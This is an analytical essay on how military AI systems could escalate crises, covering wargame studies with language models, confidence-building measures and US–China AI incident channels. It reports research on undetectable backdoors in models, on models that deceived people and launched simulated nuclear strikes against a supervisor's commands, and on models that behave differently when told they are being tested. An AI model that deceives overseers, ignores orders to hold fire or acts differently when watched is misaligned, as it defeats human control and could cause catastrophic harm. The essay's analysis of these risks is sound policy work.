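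A determined supplier could defeat the tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that testers limited to queries cannot find in any practical time. For certain simple kinds of network, they showed that even testers with full access to the finished model could not find it. Queries therefore cannot provide a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, though the proof is not evidence that any military model contains one.

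However, testing can still reveal some of the danger. The simulations that Fujimoto and Benz cite are tests, and they exposed behaviour that would give a buyer reason to reject a model for this role. Testers can also measure how often a model recommends escalation under stated conditions and whether that rate rises after an update. Interpretability methods can add evidence that a model recognised that it was in an exercise or relied on an irrelevant detail, but they cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

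A state can also limit the harm a model's bad decision could do. If inspectors establish that the model has no way to control a weapon, they do not need to predict all its outputs. This limit offers less protection when the model advises a commander, because its advice can still lead to an attack. Whether that advice would be catastrophic also depends on how the other side responds, which testing one model alone cannot measure.

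## Predicting how two closed systems act on each other

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each use AI to watch the other's forces and recommend a level of readiness. State A moves an air-defence battery to a new site for maintenance. B's software classifies the move as a possible preparation for war and recommends dispersing aircraft to reserve airfields. A's software detects the dispersal, which is associated with an imminent attack in its training data, and recommends readying missiles. The missile activity then seems to B to confirm the original warning. By this point both systems are correct that the other side has raised its readiness, and the only mistake was B's classification of the maintenance move.

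Testing either system alone would probably not reveal how the two would act on each other. Testers can check warning software against recordings of a rival's past behaviour, but those recordings are of people reacting to other people, so they can't show how the rival's new software will react to the software being tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem, in which an AI weapon on a border misinterprets warning shots as hostile and returns fire. If the guns on the other side were also automated, their software would then be responding to a real attack.

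A harmless example comes from online shopping. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook on fly genetics. The first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, because the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the second probably did not have the book and needed a margin to buy it from the first. Together the rules raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, until it reached nearly $24 million.

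The same arithmetic applies to military readiness. Suppose state A's system raises its readiness by 0.8 of a step for each step state B takes, and B's system raises its own by 1.2 steps for each step A takes. If A takes one step by mistake, B takes 1.2, A adds 0.96, and so on. Each round is 4 per cent smaller than the one before, so the process eventually stops, but only after A has taken 25 steps in total. If an update then raises B's figure from 1.2 to 1.3, each round is 4 per cent larger than the last, and the process continues until somebody intervenes. A tester who examined only B's system would see a small change in one number. Real systems do not respond in fixed proportions, but in this simple case the outcome depends on the product of the two responses, which neither state can measure alone.

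### When one false alert causes another

Suppose that each side's warning system has a 1 per cent chance of a false alert on any given day, and that an alert automatically raises that side's readiness. If the two systems are independent, the chance that both give a false alert on the same day is one in 10,000. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 days is about 0.3 per cent.

If an alert on one side triggers an alert on the other 30 per cent of the time, the chance of false alerts on both sides rises to about 0.6 per cent a day, or about 17 per cent over 30 days. The daily figure is the 1.98 per cent chance that exactly one system starts with a false alert (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), multiplied by 0.3, plus the one-in-10,000 chance that both do so by coincidence. The 30-day risk is more than 50 times as high as it would be without this triggering, although each system would still show a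 false-alert rate of 1 per cent when tested alone.

A delay for human review reduces the risk if reviewers can examine an alert before their side does anything the other side can see. Suppose they dismiss 80 per cent of the false alerts that start on their own side but only half of those that the other side triggers, because in those cases the other side's forces have actually moved.

| Arrangement | Chance in 30 days that both sides raise readiness on the same day |
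|---|---|
| Independent systems, no review | 0.3% |
| Linked systems, no review | 17% |
| Linked systems, one side reviews | 6% |
| Linked systems, both sides review | 1.8% |
| Linked systems, both sides review but dismiss only 10% of alerts | 14% |

One side can therefore remove most of the danger without the other's agreement. But the last row shows that a review achieves little if the reviewers usually defer to the machine, as the participants in the simulated drone attacks did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing cadets at the US Military Academy with similar members of the public, notes that little research has still been done on how soldiers behave.

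Sometimes a pause helps even if it is too short for anyone to think. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price stabilised soon after trading resumed. No equivalent body can stop two hostile armed forces. A state that pauses alone loses time if it is really under attack, so it will be reluctant to pause when it expects to have only minutes.

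### What happened in 1983

The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 did not start such a loop. On 26 September the Soviet Oko satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov later said that he expected an attack to begin with more missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

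According to the record, Petrov doubted a machine's warning and stopped its error from going further as a confirmed warning, at a time of high tension. The record does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one would have made such a decision on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but much of the dramatic detail in the popular accounts comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. As far as the public record shows, Soviet forces took no visible step in response to the warning, so the Americans had nothing to react to.

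The loop came closer to forming six weeks later, when NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its air forces in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising Western readiness in response. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct and without good guidance. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. Software that automatically matched the other side's alert level would have raised Western readiness before Perroots could advise against it.

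### Automatic retaliation and Perimeter

A state may want an automatic response because it makes a threat more credible. Leaders whose country has just been destroyed gain little by destroying another, so an attacker might hope they would not retaliate. A machine that retaliates without the leaders' approval removes that hope. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

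To gain this credibility, the state gives up the chance to reconsider. A fully automatic system with a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each year would have about a 26 per cent chance of doing so within 30 years. The state could not reduce this risk by being cautious in a crisis unless it kept a way to switch the system off. If the opponent learned of the switch, the threat would become less credible again.

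Automation can strengthen or weaken the incentive to strike first, depending on what it does. Suppose a leader puts the loss from being attacked first at 100 and the loss from attacking first at 70, because a surprise attack would destroy some of the rival's weapons. Attacking then makes sense only if the leader thinks there is more than a 70 per cent chance that the rival is about to attack. If automation guarantees that the rival can retaliate in full, the loss from attacking first is also 100, so attacking first has no advantage. But if fast AI-guided weapons could disable most of the rival's forces within minutes, the loss from attacking first might be only 30. Attacking would then make sense if the leader thought the chance was more than 30 per cent, and the rival would be making the same calculation.

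The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the Dead Hand system, to guarantee retaliation. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it could lead to a launch only if the leadership had activated it in a crisis and it had then lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, a small crew in a protected bunker would decide whether to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but, on these accounts, did not build one.

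Perimeter entered service in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said it was still on duty. Yarynich argued that it made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on a warning. A satellite error like the one in 1983 could not have met Perimeter's conditions, because no bombs would have exploded. These arguments are reasonable, but they come mainly from people connected with the system. Perimeter's secrecy during the Cold War limited its value as a deterrent, as with the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

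### Wargames with human players

Researchers use games because they can't experiment with real nuclear crises. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. But if the systems were closed, a rival might not see the change, or might mistake it for preparation to attack.

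RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. If so, the loop may be harder to stop than to start. RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can show that a danger is possible but not how likely it is.

A later study found less effect. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, ran crisis games as a randomised trial and varied how much AI the rival power appeared to have. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no observable effect on the players' strategy. They still tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The two results are compatible because CSIS tested uncertainty about a rival's AI, while RAND's players had to deal with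 fast machines on the battlefield. But the CSIS result supports Lonergan's (2025) warning in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* of "a great deal of hype" about how AI will transform deterrence.

### Language models as national leaders

More recent games replace the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each play the leaders of invented countries for 14 turns, while another model described the consequences. The players could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. These models are now several generations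 old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would take catastrophic actions that nobody had told them to take. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a research survey, reports that the team ran 14,400 simulations and that stronger reasoning often increased the risk. Fujimoto and Benz add that the study covered 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and that models deceived people and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The human delay in the warning example works only if the software obeys a reviewer's order to wait.

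In Payne's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. Press reports in 2026 that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises refer to this study.

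All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the game escalated it to all-out war to simulate an accident. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of such an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

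The study also shows why the pairing matters. In a scenario about a state's credibility with its allies, crises involving the same model differed greatly depending on its opponent.

| Players | Most extreme action by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 turns |
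| Claude against Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |

A tester who had run GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen no nuclear attack. Each result comes from a single game, so another run might have ended differently, but the games are direct evidence that one system's record does not predict what happens when it plays another. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that used nuclear weapons.

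A model's earlier behaviour was also a poor guide within a game. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, and an accident escalated these into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. An assessor who infers a system's aims from its past responses, as with the radars discussed earlier, could make the same mistake.

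### How the rules shape the results

The scoring in Payne's game favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Payne suggests that their training may explain this, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession could only lose territory, since the rules had no way to trade a concession for peace.

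Another rule gave the models a reason to use nuclear weapons early. The game scored a threat against cities at 850 and an ordinary nuclear threat at 350, but until someone had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities also counted as only 350. The models could not see these scores, but they could see the territory change after each turn and may have adapted to those changes.

The written briefings had a more obvious influence. One told both players that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose, from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening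 cities and giving a final warning. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios.

The moves a simulation allows can also make a crisis harder to control. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), each simulated country can take up to three actions a day and send unlimited messages, but all countries act at the same time and learn the effects the next day. A player therefore cannot recall its bombers after seeing that the other side has held back, as a real commander sometimes can.

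The strongest evidence of restraint comes from Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, offering five responses that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

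These results conflict less with Payne's than they seem. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the stories, the models or how they reacted to each other.

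Both studies included GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent asked nine models to make the last move in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
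| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Play up to 12–20 turns against another model | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the winning last move in a board game | 93–100% of runs |

The same model can therefore seem almost pacifist or almost certain to launch, depending on the test. Touchent used the board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

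The language used can also affect whether a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37 per cent when the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and five of the nine models showed no such language effect.

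Telling a model that it is being tested has a similar effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to 7 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from about 27 to almost zero. The chance of winning had the greatest influence on 17 of the 20 models before he added the sentence, whereas civilian casualties had the greatest influence on 12 afterward. An assessor who announces a safety test may therefore see a model weigh costs and benefits differently than it would for a commander.

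### Are people more cautious?

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Touchent quotes the study's own, more careful wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues point out that the game had no nuclear options. The study therefore gives some reason to expect models to be more aggressive than experts, but no evidence about which would use nuclear weapons sooner.

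Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. People who know they are playing a game may also take risks they would avoid in reality, so without that comparison, a high rate of nuclear use may reflect the rules more than the models. Human experts can also disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need many of them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games before relying on the results.

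### From a public chatbot to a military system

A closed warning system may not contain a language model. Software that classifies radar tracks does not process arguments about credibility or national honour, and its mistakes are more likely to resemble Oko's than Gemini's. An armed force that does use a commercial model may have adapted it and given it different instructions. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the base model and needs its own tests. The officers who read its advice, and the rules they follow, also affect what the other side sees.

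Small differences in a system's instructions are enough to make a guess about its behaviour unreliable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. In a newer benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was lowest for the United States, at about 10 per cent, and highest for North Korea, at 31 per cent. The two benchmarks measured different things, and part of the gap between countries in the newer one may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. But an outsider who does not know which country a closed system advises, or how its designers describe the rival, cannot apply either result to it.

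Public models are still useful for finding out what to test. Experiments with them have shown that deadlines, accidents and the choice of opponent can greatly change how a crisis unfolds, and a state can test all three on its own system. It cannot use its rival's software, but it can build a range of stand-ins, from very cautious to very aggressive, and measure how strongly its own system reacts to each. In the earlier example, state A's system responded to each step with 0.8 of a step, so the process would die out against any rival whose figure was below 1.25. If A halved its own reaction to 0.4, the limit would rise to 2.5. A would still not know its rival's figure, but the process would die out for many more of the possible values.

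## Communicating before and during a crisis

State A in the last example could calm a crisis by changing its own software. It could also make its forces easier to understand by telling its rival, for example, when it will hold a trial or how its patrol boats react when another ship approaches. Such confidence-building measures don't require access to code. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them.

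### What to say in peacetime

Two governments can start by explaining their terms to each other. This discloses only vocabulary, but it can prevent a false alarm if one navy announces "autonomous patrols" and means an autopilot, while its neighbour thinks it means a gun that chooses its own targets. Puscas gives a precedent from cybersecurity, where the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2013 to share lists of their national terms and hoped eventually to write a common glossary. A state can abuse definitions by leaving its own weapons out of them. In 2018 China described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would have restricted China very little.

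Advance notice of a test or deployment gives its place, date and rough size, so that a trial of fifty armed drones near a border does not look like the start of an attack. The most developed model is the Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990. Under its 2011 version, a state gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops and invites observers if there are 13,000 or more. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the threshold for inviting observers, and Western governments suspected that the true number was much higher. An honest notice can also fail. In January 1995 a Russian radar crew mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crew.

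Notification rules based on troop numbers don't suit software, because an update can change what a whole fleet does without any visible activity. If states announced every update, the important ones would be hard to pick out. A state could instead announce only updates that change when a weapon may fire, but its rival would have to trust that the unannounced updates don't change this.

A government can also publish how it reviews new weapons. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior officials to approve certain systems before development and again before use, though it does not give the results of those reviews. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which states that expect their rivals to rush untested AI into service may do the same. A published procedure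 might keep states from wrongly expecting this of a rival, because it is some evidence that the rival is not rushing. The evidence is weaker in wartime, because the directive allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review when the military need is urgent.

### When crewed and uncrewed craft meet

Under the international rules for preventing collisions, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly shows two red lights, one above the other. An uncrewed vessel could similarly show an agreed signal that nobody is aboard and broadcast the radio details of its control station. A captain who got no reply from the vessel would then know whom to call and be less likely to take the silence for defiance. But an owner could put the signal on a boat carrying commandos, and an opponent may be more willing to seize a craft if it knows nobody will get hurt. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an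 American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later.

A signal showing whether a person controls the weapons would be less useful. Some weapons can switch modes during a mission, and nobody on a passing ship could check whether the signal was true.

Rules for encounters are easier to check because both sides can see whether a vessel obeys them. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet warships had to stay well clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Their navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not settle political disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about rights of passage through Soviet waters. In 2014 the United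 States, China and other Pacific naval powers adopted a similar but non-binding code for unplanned encounters.

Such rules rely on captains' judgement. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its programming even when it no longer makes sense. They propose a separate incidents agreement for autonomous systems. It would have to replace "well clear" with a distance in metres and specify what an uncrewed vessel does if another ship comes closer than that.

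This precision would help an opponent. If a patrol boat always turns away at 500 metres, a few fishing boats can drive it out of disputed waters without breaking any rule. The owner could instead promise only that the boat will never do certain things, such as aim at a ship that has not fired, and keep the rest of its behaviour secret.

### Which model suits military AI?

Horowitz and Scharre look for confidence-building measures that rivals would adopt out of a shared interest in avoiding accidental war, and they discuss the drawbacks of each. Puscas is more concerned with what many governments could accept. Her study covers AI in international security as a whole, and she asked states about a list of possible measures in a workshop and a survey. She found growing support for confidence-building measures but no advanced multilateral talks on what they would be. In the talks on autonomous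 weapons, some governments insisted that confidence-building must not replace a treaty, while others, such as Türkiye, wanted to prioritize it.

The Vienna Document is stricter than anything governments have seriously discussed for AI, since it combines annual data exchanges with inspections. Its counts of troops and tanks have no good equivalent in software. The duty to explain unusual military activity transfers best. Any member can ask another about such activity, and the other has to reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian forces gathering on its borders, and said that Russia failed to answer in time. The request did not prevent the invasion, but it put on record that Russia had been asked to explain the buildup.

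Forty-eight hours is far too long to wait if a machine has just opened fire. Two navies that meet often could agree on a faster procedure long before a hundred governments agreed on a list, so the naval model seems the better place to start.

### An uncrewed vessel opens fire

Suppose one of state A's uncrewed patrol vessels fires a missile at one of state B's coastguard ships and kills two sailors. Nobody ordered the shot. The captain of another of B's ships sees three more of A's vessels on radar and has to decide whether to sink them.

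A should send its first message to that captain by ordinary marine radio, and to B's naval headquarters at the same time. A will have no time to draft it then, so it needs to have already prepared the wording and authorised a duty officer to send it.

| Time | What A can say | What B can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | "Our vessel fired at 02:14. We gave no order. We have told the other three to lock their weapons and sail south. If one comes towards you, you may disable it." | Whether the three vessels turn south |
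| First day | Which software the vessel was running, when it last changed, what the command log shows and what A does not yet know. All vessels of this type are returning to port. | Satellite images of the ports, and whether A's other forces remain at normal readiness |
| First month | The probable cause and the evidence for it, an offer of compensation, and what A will change before the vessels sail again | The original log, a replay of the sensor recording and a test of a sister vessel |

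The permission to disable the other vessels makes the first message more believable, because a state starting an attack would not readily give them up. It also protects B's crew if the vessels ignore A's orders. Within the same ten minutes, A should send hashes of the control station's log and of any data the vessel has transmitted, so B can later check that nobody altered those records after the first message. This is a faster version of Altmann's proposal to deposit hashes with an intermediary.

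The first message says nothing about a malfunction, because A cannot know yet whether there was one.

### Why the owner may not know the cause

A's engineers may never find a broken part. Horowitz and Scharre note that an autonomous system can do something its commander would not have wanted without malfunctioning. It may have applied a rule correctly in a situation that nobody foresaw. If a neural network identified the target, the engineers will not be able to explain the decision by reading the software. They may also be unable to reproduce it, because the vessel probably stored only part of its sensor data.

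B may have some of the evidence. If B's ship was jamming the vessel's radar at 02:14, the jamming may have caused the false target, and only B knows which signals it sent. B will hesitate to share this, since doing so would reveal details of its electronic weapons. An outsider might also have broken into the vessel's software to provoke a war.

Early accounts are often wrong even when investigators can interview a crew. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, the Pentagon said the airliner had been descending towards the ship, outside its air corridor. The ship's recordings showed the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor.

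### Why the opponent may not believe it

B learns almost nothing from A's statement alone that the shot was unintended, because A would say so either way. The missile's flight path does not help either. A faulty firing circuit usually sends a shot in no particular direction, but faulty targeting software can produce a well-aimed attack on the wrong ship, which looks just like a deliberate one.

An accidental shot during a crisis will also seem suspiciously timed, because a fleet that averages one a year has only about a 4 per cent chance of one in any given two weeks. But software errors are more likely than usual in a crisis, when vessels patrol more, meet more foreign ships and face more jamming.

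Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the shot was unintended. The figures here are judgements, like those used earlier for battlefield evidence. B might think A 80 per cent likely to withdraw the whole class of vessels at once after an accident, and 20 per cent likely after a deliberate attack. If A withdraws them, B's estimate rises to 50 per cent. A log that matches the early hash and contains no order to fire might be seven times as likely after an accident as after an attack, which would raise the estimate to about 88 per cent. If B's engineers then watch a sister vessel make the same mistake in a test, and this is five times as likely after an accident, the estimate reaches about 97 per cent.

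These ratios assume that A did not plan the deception in advance. A careful attacker could have prepared a false log and installed the same "fault" in every vessel, in which case the later evidence would add much less. The purpose of the attack would be harder to disguise. If A's forces move into the waters the coastguard ship was guarding, B has good reason to disbelieve the log.

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. India waited two days before publicly blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint inquiry, which did not take place. In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. The launch was probably unintended, as India had said, but its first explanation was at best incomplete. India could have said on the first evening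 that it had not meant to launch the missile, and explained the cause later.

An excuse can also be partly true. In February 2023 China said a balloon over the United States was a civilian research craft that the wind had blown off course. American officials were confident it was built for spying, but General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, later said winds had probably pushed it off its intended route.

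### Investigating together

In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two men. Britain and Russia came close to war, but agreed to put the facts before a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905 the commission reported that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

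A similar commission could examine the patrol vessel. A would have to disclose its log and sensor recording, and B its jamming. With both, the commission could find a cause that neither state could have found alone, and B would be less likely to retaliate for an attack that A had not intended. But B could abuse the inquiry to get the targeting software, and A could stall or withhold evidence. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly recovered the flight recorders of the Korean airliner it shot down in 1983, and the Russian government disclosed this only in 1992. As a compromise, neutral engineers could replay the recording on a sealed copy of the vessel's software and report only whether it fired again and what change in the recording stopped it.

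### Hotlines that worked and calls that went unanswered

All of this depends on someone answering. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 as a telegraph link rather than a telephone. Puscas records that they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American aircraft heading for the ship were going only to investigate. His message explained a movement that Soviet forces could see and might have misread, which is what A's first message is meant to do.

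The record between the United States and China is worse. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach somebody in authority. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that calls on the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In April 2023 North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls.

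Some calls go unanswered for reasons that better equipment would not fix. Sometimes no officer is allowed to speak until the leadership has decided what to say. In other cases, a government may refuse a call to show its anger, or because it thinks a reliable line would encourage the other side to take more risks near its coast.

The answer to a call can also be misleading. In February 2018, American officers in Syria used their line to the Russian military when a column advanced on their position. The Russians said the force was not theirs. American aircraft then attacked it and killed a number of Russian mercenaries. The Russian officers may have been lying, or they may not have known who was in the column. An officer asked to account for an uncrewed vessel could easily know just as little about it.

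Communication lines in regular use are probably more dependable. Operators in Washington and Moscow have tested their line every hour, and American and Russian officers in Syria spoke almost daily, so neither side had to decide in the middle of a crisis whether calling was a concession. An incident channel for AI would also benefit from regular traffic, such as notices of trials and reports of minor faults. But a state could abuse the channel to plant false reports, or to learn from the other side's questions what that side's sensors had seen.

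### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which is almost identical but refers to AI instead of SI throughout.

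President Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the difference may not matter. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with a simple targeting program could argue that the program doesn't count as super intelligence.

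Neither announcement mentions military systems. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel, what the procedure would be or which incidents would require its use. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of uncontrolled AI agents and of cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had similar cases in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, also considered an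 incident that affected nuclear command and control, and said both leaders should hear about it quickly.

An incident in which a patrol vessel opened fire would fit better under a separate arrangement. China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the civilian and military channels have different operators, the two governments will need to decide in advance which to use when a military AI system goes wrong.

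Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue, including exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced less than the two governments had appeared to promise in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

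The most direct statement about military AI came a day later, in a television interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes. He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an AI system on a patrol vessel fired a single missile without human involvement, it would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, since one missile might not count as a major operation.

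VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appears in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a general remark by Xi that AI should remain under human control. An assessor therefore has even less evidence than after the 2024 Biden–Xi meeting, when both governments published the same sentence.

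Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese naval officers could work through the case of the patrol vessel without disclosing any software. They would need to settle who calls whom at 02:15, in which language, and what the person who answers may say without first getting approval from their government.
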